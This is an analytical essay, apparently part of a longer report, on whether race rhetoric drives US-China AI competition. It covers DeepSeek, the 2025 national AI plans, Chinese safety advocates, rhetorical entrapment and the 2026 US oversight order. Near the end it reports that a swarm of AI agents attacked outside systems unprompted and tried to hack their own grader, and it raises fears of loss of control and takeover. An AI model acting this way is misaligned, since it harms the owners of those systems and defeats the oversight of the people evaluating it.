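The agencies also accuse DeepSeek of copying to train R1 and V3, and call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data. But at least eight of the twelve American models they list in DeepSeek's case, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1. Copying from those models cannot explain the original R1, which shocked Washington in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may be referring to the updated versions.

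In the R1 paper, DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base version only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. This account does not cover the later stages of V3's training. Still, the jump in AIME scores came from a stage in which the model learned from having its own attempts checked. Copying may have given DeepSeek a better starting point, but it is unlikely to account for the whole result.

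Copying on this scale is good evidence that Chinese companies will break American rules to catch up. How much it tells us about the Chinese government's aims depends on how much more likely an expansionist government would be to allow it than a security-seeking one. A security-seeking government that feared falling behind would also be tempted to allow it. If it would do so 80% as often as an expansionist one, an observer who began 80% confident that China was security-seeking should drop to about 76%, which is still above the two-thirds threshold in the opening section. Evidence that Beijing had ordered the copying for its army should change that estimate much more than evidence that it knew about the copying.

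Copying also complicates the case for racing. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), written after the release of Kimi K3, describes China as a free rider on American AI. If Chinese companies are free riders, a faster American programme gives them better models to copy. And if distillation is the core of their strategy, an American slowdown would slow them too. The hawks' best evidence of bad conduct therefore weakens their usual objection to restraint, which is that China would carry on alone.

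China could probably carry on to some extent. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a test in which ten AI agents each had to train another model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best on the benchmarks, closing a median of 76% of the gap to a professionally trained model. The agents from MiniMax and Z.AI came second and third, with 57% and 52%. The American agencies accuse both companies of copying, and copying may partly explain why their agents are so good, but those agents can now do some of the work of building models.

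Schweller's logic is sound, and even Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, accepts that deterrence is the standard prescription for a greedy state. But Schweller cannot supply evidence that China is greedy rather than insecure.

The competition may come from both China's aims and a security dilemma. Liff and Ikenberry, in *Racing toward Tragedy?*, find that military competition in Asia has grown out of security dilemmas and real conflicts of interest, such as territorial disputes. Beijing could be determined to take Taiwan and still be building AI partly because it fears American AI. Deterrence would be the right policy towards that ambition but might worsen the fear. The two motives are hard to separate, because AI built out of fear would also make China's army better able to take the island.

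Even if China is expansionist, American rhetoric could do harm. An expansionist government might be pursuing AI at a moderate pace, as one tool among many, until American officials persuade it that superintelligence will decide everything. This would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because the belief in a hostile rival was true from the start, but the rhetoric would still have made the race faster.

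### Programmes older than the rhetoric

A simpler objection is that China started first. In 2006 its government adopted a science and technology plan that ran to 2020 and included large state projects to develop advanced chips. In 2014 it set a goal for the main parts of its chip industry to reach an advanced international level by 2030, and set up the first state chip fund, with about 139 billion yuan. In May 2015 it published Made in China 2025, a programme for ten industries, from information technology and aircraft to farm machinery. Chinese suppliers were to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. All this came before American politicians began talking about an AI race in 2017.

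This argument refutes the strongest version of the claim about rhetoric. American talk of an AI race cannot have caused programmes that began before it. China would have had a large, state-supported chip industry, and probably a large AI industry, even if no American had ever talked about winning an AI race.

The dates prove less about what came afterwards, because a country can begin a programme for one reason and enlarge it for another. That may or may not explain the size of the third chip fund in 2024. The United States may also have influenced the early programmes. In 2013, a year before the first fund, the National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence collected data through American technology companies, which gave Beijing a new reason to want its own chips. That would have been a reaction to American spying rather than to rhetoric, so it supports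 the view that conduct drives competition, though the 2006 plan predates both the revelations and the rhetoric.

Made in China 2025 was an industrial policy, and trying to make better tractors and trains is different from racing for superintelligence. Americans could have used the same facts to describe it as ordinary economic competition. These programmes explain why China had the engineers and factories to compete in AI, but they don't show whether its leaders saw AI as a contest that only one country could win.

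After American officials attacked Made in China 2025 during the trade war of 2018, Chinese officials stopped promoting the programme, and the premier left it out of his annual report in March 2019. This was a small test of whether toning down rhetoric reduces a rival's suspicion. American officials remained suspicious, and they had good reason to judge the programme by its subsidies, which continued, rather than by its name.

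### Companies with reasons of their own

DeepSeek, the private company that built R1, belongs to Liang Wenfeng, who funded its research with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In May 2024 an earlier DeepSeek model was so cheap that it set off a price war in China, and Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies cut their prices. They were competing with one another for Chinese customers. American companies were also competing with one another at home, and would want to release better models before their competitors even if China had no AI industry.

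The crash in January 2025 fits this explanation. Shareholders sold Nvidia because they feared that cheap models would need fewer of its chips, which is a commercial concern rather than a military one. MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US* found no sign that the large American companies were cutting their AI spending in response, and Meta still planned to invest up to $65 billion that year. Commercial motives are enough to explain why a company with a billion customers would spend heavily on a technology that might replace its products.

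People often answer the hawks by pointing out that R1 began as a hedge fund's side project, which is poor evidence of a national campaign. R1's private origin does undermine the idea that Beijing planned the breakthrough, but it is less reassuring about what happens next. On 17 February 2025, four weeks after R1's release, Xi invited Liang and other entrepreneurs to a meeting in Beijing. A government can adopt or subsidise a capability it did not build, or order the owner to share it, and Mearsheimer's argument does not depend on who built it.

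Commercial motives explain very well why companies develop models so fast, and executives' use of race rhetoric doesn't show that the rhetoric causes that speed. But profit does not explain what governments have done. Nvidia lost sales because of the American chip controls, and Chinese AI companies ran short of good chips when Beijing stopped them from buying the H200. In both cases officials put security ahead of commercial interests, and their beliefs about the rival must be part of the reason. Governments also decide whether to regulate AI companies, so a belief in a race can increase the danger by persuading them not to, even when it adds nothing to the companies' motives.

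### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about events that have not happened yet, or have happened only in part.

| Event | If rhetoric drives the race | If capabilities drive it | If profit drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders soften their language while both countries' AI keeps improving | State programmes ease off | They continue or grow | Company spending hardly changes |
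| Leaders harden their language while the rival's AI stalls | State programmes grow anyway | They level off | Company spending follows sales |
| A friendly country builds equally good AI | Little alarm, unless leaders call it a rival | Alarm much like that over China | Companies respond as to any competitor |

The first event, in which both governments drop the language of winning, is the most useful because the explanations differ most in what they predict would follow. If racing continued for years afterward, that would count against the claim about rhetoric. If it eased while models kept getting better, Mearsheimer would have difficulty explaining why. Sullivan's milder language in April 2023 was a partial test, and Beijing's reaction did not support the claim about rhetoric. But he spoke for only one government, the chip controls stayed in place, and the change was too brief to show much.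 A chip plant takes years to build, so a Chinese official persuaded by a speech in April could not have shown it by July.

A friendly country's success would also test Mearsheimer's view. France's Mistral has released capable open models since 2023 without causing anything like the alarm over R1. The comparison is inexact because Mistral's models have usually trailed the best American ones by more than R1 did. If a French company matched the best American models and Washington stayed calm, the number and quality of a country's models could not be what frightens American officials. That would not prove that race rhetoric was responsible for their fear, since decades of alliance with France could also explain their calm.

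Internal documents would help too. A Chinese planning paper from early 2025 would support the claim about rhetoric if it justified higher spending by citing American talk about AGI, and would support the reply if it cited o1's performance or the loss of access to Nvidia's chips. On the American side, historians could look for programmes that officials had rejected before 20 January 2025 and approved in the weeks after it. If they found only programmes already under way, that would suggest R1 gave officials a better argument for a race they had already chosen.

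## The 2025 plan "Winning the Race" and its effect on cooperation

President Trump ordered a national AI strategy in the first days of his second term, just as DeepSeek's R1 was alarming Washington. His administration published it on 23 July 2025 as "Winning the Race". The plan opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its introduction, reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), compares this race to the space race.

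Three days later Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for governing AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*, Cairns quotes Li's complaint that global AI governance was "still fragmented". Global Times (2025) reported that China had also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai.

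Some specialists believe that the opening of the American plan undercut people in China who were arguing for safety rules. If so, race rhetoric can do damage even when it provokes no new weapon or AI programme.

### Two plans, three days apart

The two governments' plans, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), cover many of the same topics.

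| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Fund research on understanding and controlling AI; test leading models for cyber and weapons risks; screen orders for synthetic DNA | Assess risks and match rules to them; build testing systems; share information about threats |
| **Exports** | Sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software; tighten chip controls on adversaries | Reduce and remove technology barriers; share open-source technology; help poorer countries build AI |
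| **Standards** | Promote American values and innovation; counter authoritarian influence | Work through global standards bodies, with industry taking part |
| **International bodies** | Resist burdensome rules and Chinese influence; work with like-minded countries | Make the United Nations the main channel; support its new scientific panel and dialogue on AI |

ANSI (2025), the American standards institute, traces the Chinese plan's 13 points to an initiative that Xi announced in October 2023. Officials could hardly have written and agreed on them in the three days between the two plans, so the Chinese plan was not an answer to the American one.

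The American and Chinese plans were closest on safety. "Winning the Race" acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and it called for the Pentagon's research agency to lead a programme on the problem. The Chinese plan also called for research to make AI easier to interpret. The American reasoning was partly military, because armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. Even a government determined to race could accept that argument, and a Chinese scientist who read beyond the American plan's first page could have used it to argue for the same research at home.

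The American and Chinese governments mean somewhat different things by safety, however. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares official texts from 2023 to 2025, finds that American officials treat AI as a system to optimise, while Chinese officials tie its security to social stability, control of information and technological self-reliance. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese AI safety rule may be meant to stop a chatbot from discussing forbidden subjects.

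The American and Chinese plans differ most on trade and institutions. "Winning the Race" has a section titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" and proposes new export controls on the components of chipmaking machines. The Chinese plan calls for removing technology barriers, which would presumably include such controls.

Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says the American government treats AI as a contest with a single finish line. That description fits the opening of the plan better than the rest, much of which concerns adoption and exports. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, described a competition for customers, which has no finish line, when he said, according to Transformer, that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack".

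American policy was also less consistent than the slogan suggested. The US government let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China that same month, and Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of chip controls as evidence that the United States has not consistently raced. A Chinese official who judged American policy by the plan's first sentence would have thought it more single-minded than it was. Many Americans had judged a Chinese plan in much the same way in 2017, by its most quotable line.

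### A remark in Shanghai

Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, was at the Shanghai conference when the American plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails.

Suppose a Chinese ministry is considering a rule that would hold back every new model for three months of testing. Supporters argue that an accident would hurt China whatever the Americans do. Opponents reply that China can't risk the delay, and after 23 July they can cite an official American document as proof that the Americans are racing. The plan makes the delay look more damaging, even though an untested model is as dangerous as before.

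Chinese advocates of AI safety testing may also start to look disloyal. Sheehan (2026) notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that technical research on the safety of the most advanced AI has a long history in the United States and is newer in China. A Chinese advocate of testing is therefore likely to cite American papers and attend meetings with American researchers. Officials who see the United States as bent on dominance are more likely to distrust a colleague who has adopted American arguments for slowing down.

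In the opening section's game, an announcement led a state to race by lowering its confidence in its rival. Here, the announcement only has to help one group of officials win an argument against another, even if the leaders' opinion of the rival stays the same.

The remark is weak evidence because it comes second-hand from one unnamed person, but it does not sound like propaganda. Chinese officials like to present their country as balancing innovation with safety, so someone repeating the official line would more likely have boasted about China's guardrails than admitted that the people who supported them were struggling.

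There is little other evidence of this kind. In July 2026 Sacks and Paul Triolo discussed a "securitization feedback loop", in which treating AI as a matter of national security deprives safety advocates of resources in both countries. The term comes from the notes to Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026). This discussion supports the participant's account but is not independent evidence, because Sacks is the source of both. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement", but she did not name a Chinese rule that had failed because of it.

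Safety advocates were prominent at the same conference. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* describes the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, at which the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people might use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that humans could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves.

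China also kept regulating AI. Sheehan writes that over four years it built the most extensive AI regulations in the world, including compulsory registration and testing of models, and that it recently added strict rules for companion chatbots. In July 2026 Xi spoke in person at the Shanghai conference and called for measures to prevent "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, believes this was the first time he had publicly applied the phrase specifically to AI.

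So the American plan did not stop Chinese leaders from taking more interest in safety, but it may have slowed their progress on the safety rules that matter most in a race. Requiring companies to label AI-generated pictures does not put China at a disadvantage against the United States, but a rule that delays its best models might set it back considerably. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, writes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models and concentrates on how people use them. One would expect this if the participant was right.

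But the pattern is older than the American plan. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, had already found that Beijing's growing concern about safety was linked to geopolitical competition. A month before the plan came out, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was to promote AI for economic growth. Lu has a simpler explanation for what changed afterwards. Officials thought the dangers of the most advanced AI were remote while Chinese models were well behind, and began to take them seriously as Chinese companies caught up. On this account, China's safety policy depended mainly on what its models could do, and American rhetoric was at most a minor obstacle.

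### Chinese scholars and the Foreign Ministry

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes the fullest Chinese case against the race narrative in the 2026 essay *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao argues that people who think they are in a race put speed first, and that sharing information about risks then becomes politically sensitive. Xiao adds that the narrative encourages policymakers to see even "defensive or precautionary measures" as offensive, which is the security dilemma, and makes it hard for politicians to propose cooperation "without appearing to concede advantage".

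Xiao also warns of a danger specific to AI, that the victims of a malfunction may be unable to tell it from an attack. Governments that already think of each other as opponents in a race are more likely to assume it was deliberate. For instance, a faulty American program that disrupted a Chinese power grid might look like sabotage. Xiao wants the two countries to rehearse such incidents and agree on how to contact each other when one occurs.

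*AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published on the eve of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, put more of the blame on Washington, where the language of "winning the AI race" had come to dominate policy. But it also reported that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts (Track II dialogues) had continued quietly for years. One of these, on the digital economy, produced a joint text in October 2025 (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). The participants listed the American plan's call for dominance among recent American developments, alongside tariffs and trade blacklists. They evidently thought the language worth recording, but it had not stopped them from meeting.

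The Chinese government entered the argument more directly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, but only as far as American companies could slow without losing their lead over China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports the reaction. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson and the only Chinese official to comment on Amodei's proposal, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI. Among commentators, Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, feared that containing China was pushing safety aside in American policy, and Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said that the United States would not be able to hold back China's progress.

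Global Times chooses its commentators, so their agreement with the Foreign Ministry adds little to what Guo said. The episode was a response to Amodei's call for restraint, which Chinese advocates of safety might have welcomed if he had not tied it to keeping China behind. Xin objected that governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Anyone in Beijing who then proposed slowing down would have had to explain why this was not simply what the Americans wanted.

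### Senator Sanders and his guests

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the US Capitol about the dangers of AI. Two scientists from North American universities took part, along with two Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

Critics objected to the guest list before the guests had spoken. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns, but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in a post quoted by Domino Theory that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". A columnist for Townhall (2026) wrote of Sanders that one might wonder "whose side he's really on".

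The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* gives little support to these suspicions. Zeng and Xue made points that many American researchers also make. Zeng said that nobody yet had scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence safe, and that AI should never control nuclear weapons. Xue called the story of a race between the two countries "inaccurate" and suggested that they look for areas where both would gain, such as safety standards.

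The critics had a case. Xue was more than a private scholar, since he chairs an expert committee backed by China's science ministry. Sanders was also promoting a ban on new data centres, which would slow American AI whatever China did. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called that idea "idiocy" because it would give China an edge. Politicians in both parties often use China as an argument against domestic regulation, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents. Warner objected to the policy, and someone could agree with him without thinking that Sanders was wrong to talk to Chinese scientists. Bessent and the Townhall columnist objected to the contact itself.

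The accusation of disloyalty did Sanders little harm. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists could sit down with scientists, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Trump met Xi two weeks later, and the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI. A president can meet the rival without looking disloyal, and a well-known senator can survive the accusation, but it is more likely to deter a junior official, or a researcher who depends on government grants and could quietly decline the next invitation.

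An important flaw in the comparison with China is that Chinese leaders had not announced a race for dominance, and their plan of July 2025 was full of the language of solidarity. Sanders's critics relied instead on an American belief in a race and on Chinese conduct. Representative Pat Harrigan, for example, cited Beijing's decision to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up. If the first line of the American plan had been milder, Chinese opponents of safety rules would have lost a good quotation, but they could likewise have pointed to American conduct, since the chip controls served their purpose at least as well.

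Politicians who defend such contacts cannot count on much public enthusiasm either. The survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Talk of a race may have contributed to the American and Chinese results, but people in powerful countries may simply expect their own governments to be able to manage AI.

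### Cooperation as a bid for influence

China's cooperative language may itself be a way of competing. In July 2026, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes it as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. DW (2026) reports that Beijing uses the language of "inclusive AI" to argue for its own vision of global rules.

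China's 2025 plan called for the United Nations to be the main channel for cooperation on AI. Poorer countries, which China was offering to help, have most of the votes there. The plan also called for removing technology barriers, which would give Chinese companies better chips. It did not commit China to limit any AI system or let foreigners inspect one, so China could have issued it whether or not it intended to cooperate.

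The American plan was also a bid for influence. It called for selling complete packages of American technology abroad so that allies would not come to depend on rivals. Both governments hoped to become the world's supplier and write its rules, but China's plan described this as helping other countries, while the American plan described it as winning. The Chinese wording is weak evidence of China's aims, but it gave Chinese safety advocates an official text to cite. The first line of the American plan did not give American safety advocates similar support.

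Chinese officials also have good reasons to blame American rhetoric. Doing so lets them present the failure to cooperate as Washington's fault and gives them an argument against the chip controls. It also appeals to third countries that dislike having to choose a side. Sheehan worries about a related tactic, in which China would offer to do more about safety if the United States relaxed its controls. He thinks American officials should reject such a bargain, because a government that treats safety as a concession will not work on it seriously.

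These motives are a reason to discount what Guo said, and to some extent what Xiao and Xue said, since both work at a state university. The motives don't show that the complaint is false. Sanders's critics, who had no wish to help Beijing's case, showed publicly that an American who discusses safety with Chinese experts risks being accused of disloyalty.

Nothing as open is available from the Chinese side. Lawfare points out that China's information controls make it difficult to question AI there. Chinese safety advocates who lose an argument may have lost to censors or to officials with growth targets, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether an American slogan had made any difference.

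## The 2026 fight over AI oversight and the rhetorical entrapment of policymakers

In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to Bernie Sanders's Chinese guests, but he was also worried about an American AI model. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. By May the White House had drafted an order that would let officials examine the most powerful new models before companies released them.

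President Trump postponed that order on 21 May, saying it might endanger America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed an almost identical one. In September the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace, and he refused. These events test the idea of rhetorical entrapment because they show how leaders who had promised to win a race acted when they had reasons to restrain it.

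### How public words can bind

The idea of rhetorical entrapment comes from *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001), which asks why the EU agreed to admit the countries of central and eastern Europe when many of its members expected to lose by it. The newcomers were poor and would compete for farm subsidies and regional funds. But western European governments had said throughout the Cold War that they were building a community for all of Europe's democracies, and the founding treaty allowed any European state to apply. The applicants and their supporters quoted these promises back to them. Reluctant governments could delay and bargain, but they could not refuse outright without looking like hypocrites. Accession talks opened in 1998.

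Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson (2007), in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, argued that such pressure, which they called rhetorical coercion, works even if nobody changes their mind. One side argues publicly from principles its opponent has already endorsed, until the opponent has no reply the public would accept. Their example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Israeli leaders had long linked full citizenship to military service, so they found it hard to answer Druze demands for equal treatment.

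In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses standing at home. He called these losses audience costs. They make threats more believable, since a leader who would lose standing by retreating is less likely to retreat, but they also make it harder to back out of a crisis that nobody wanted.

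Policymakers can therefore be trapped by their own rhetoric only if they have made a public commitment clear enough to contradict, an audience can punish them for contradicting it, and an opponent will quote it back to them.

In the opening section's assurance game, even a small punishment for restraint can push a leader to race. Suppose a leader who has promised to win pays an audience cost *c* for holding back, whatever the rival does. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is then worth 4*p* − *c* and racing is still worth 2 + *p*, so the leader holds back only if *p* ≥ (2 + *c*)/3. With no audience cost, the threshold is the original 67%. An audience cost of half a point raises it to 83%, and at one point the leader must be certain that the rival will hold back. Above one point, the leader races even against a rival who is certain to hold back, although joint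 restraint would still be better for the country.

Officials in the rival state can make the same calculation. If they think being seen to hold back would be too politically damaging for an American president, they should doubt that the United States will show restraint, even if the president privately wants it. The same mechanism could also favour restraint, since a president who had publicly promised to match a Chinese slowdown would suffer politically for breaking that promise.

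Later research suggests that leaders can often escape rhetorical entrapment. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders usually avoid making threats too clear to back out of, and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in a 2012 survey experiment that a president who justified a retreat by citing new information lost much less support. An AI model that alarms the banks gives policymakers this kind of new information to cite when they change position.

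### The race argument as a case against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win at AI. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by going faster will last, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that the country will end up safer overall.

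Abiri disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so he thinks it foolish to give up lasting safety for a lead that will soon vanish. He also argues that clear rules can speed companies up by removing uncertainty about their liability, and that unregulated models would give enemies tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The argument about vanishing leads is less decisive than it looks, because if leads are short, a delay of a few months could also lose one, as opponents of regulation fear. Abiri also acknowledges that much of the research on whether rules help or hinder innovation concerns environmental regulation. An emissions standard may well lead a car company to invent a better engine, but that does not show that an AI company would gain from waiting for an inspector. His third point is stronger, because a dangerous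 model can harm the country that built it whether or not that country is ahead.

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines who makes the race argument and what they want. One co-author drew on it for the article in Transformer, which traces the argument back to 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A group that Meta funds later used the same argument against state AI laws in general.

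OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan mentions China more than 30 times. The company uses the goal of beating China to argue for building data centres faster, putting more AI into government, and loosening copyright limits on training data. According to Transformer, it had made a similar argument in 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in government funding. One official concluded that it was only a sales pitch.

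Companies have also used the AI race to support opposite policies, with Anthropic arguing for tighter chip controls and Nvidia arguing against them. This flexibility makes the race argument useful to lobbyists, but it should also make it weak at entrapping policymakers, because a politician who has promised to win the race has not committed to any particular chip policy.

The argument has not always succeeded, either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models, and a year later he signed a milder law on the same subject. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned Congress that America would lose to China without it. The House passed the ban, but it never became law.

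### Twelve days between two orders

On 19 May 2026, two days before the planned signing, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that Trump wanted the country "to win the AI race against all other countries in the world". Vance said the administration also wanted to protect people and was trying to balance safety against innovation. He evidently thought that talk of winning was compatible with some oversight.

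Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to begin. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a longer version of his remarks, in which he also praised the jobs AI was bringing and said the order "could have been a blocker".

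Reporters soon offered other explanations. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, called the president that morning and told him the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. White House staff had thought Sacks supported the order, but the night before the call he had begun to worry that a voluntary review might become mandatory. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* adds that opponents of the order found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff.

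Some of this is disputed. Musk said that he spoke to Trump only after the decision and still did not know what was in the order, and *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. The postponement may also have had a more trivial cause. *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov, 2026) cites people familiar with the plans who said that several of the chief executives due at the ceremony could not come.

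The industry was divided over the order. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which the review would have covered, had both indicated support for the order.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely, and to help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will also get early access. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to devise classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and set the threshold for which models count.

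Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a major change for an administration that had mostly left AI companies alone. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described it as nearly identical to the May draft, and the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only two notable differences. The government's early access fell from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and officials now had to consult the commerce secretary.

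Trump may have signed only because the review was shortened. That was a real concession, because a model that takes more than a month to test properly will now reach its first outside users before officials have finished. But if Trump's words had trapped him, he would have needed to abandon the order or explain why he had changed his mind, and he did neither. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order itself, opens by crediting America's lead to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the order will ensure that the United States remains the global leader. In June the White House was therefore justifying the order with the same lead that Trump had given in May as a reason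 not to sign it.

The order also disclaims any power to require licences or permits for AI models, as the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. Yet that same month the government used export-control law to ban Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The ban took the country's best models off the market, which is hard to reconcile with trying to win a race, and it was much harsher than the review that Trump had called a possible "blocker".

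### A slowdown inside the race

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

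He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law might forbid such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could verify that everyone was complying.

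Amodei had used race rhetoric for years, and he did not retract it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which he agreed with Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". He argued that Chinese developers would run the very risks American companies were trying to avoid and, if lucky, could dominate democracies militarily. He concluded that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

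Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on safety would greatly reduce the danger, but under his rule, American companies can gain a year only if they are at least a year ahead. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within about four months of its preview. If the lead is still a matter of months, the first two steps can't provide enough time. China would have to slow down too, which makes the third step essential, although Amodei allows that some of the steps may be much harder than others.

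Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of the argument vague. Amodei does not specify which abilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long, or how a better model would produce a better army without the factories, minerals and engineers that an army also needs. Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control and his treatment of AI as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, since Amodei does write that the Chinese projects would risk losing control. But if they probably would lose control, the main danger of a Chinese lead is China's carelessness, and helping China to be careful might do more good than staying ahead of it.

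Amodei's critics could use his premise against him. Anyone who believes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger has already conceded that slowing down is risky, which leaves only the size of the lead to argue about. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues against the slowdown and praises Trump's instincts. Amodei had hedged his proposal, either to make it acceptable in Washington or because he believed the hedge, but this did not protect him from the charge he was trying to avoid, that his plan would help China.

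Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objected to him as the messenger, agreeing that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asking why the company winning it should set the pace. Anthropic was about to go public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A leader in any market gains if everyone agrees to slow down together. But the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who were trying to catch up with Anthropic, also supported the proposal.

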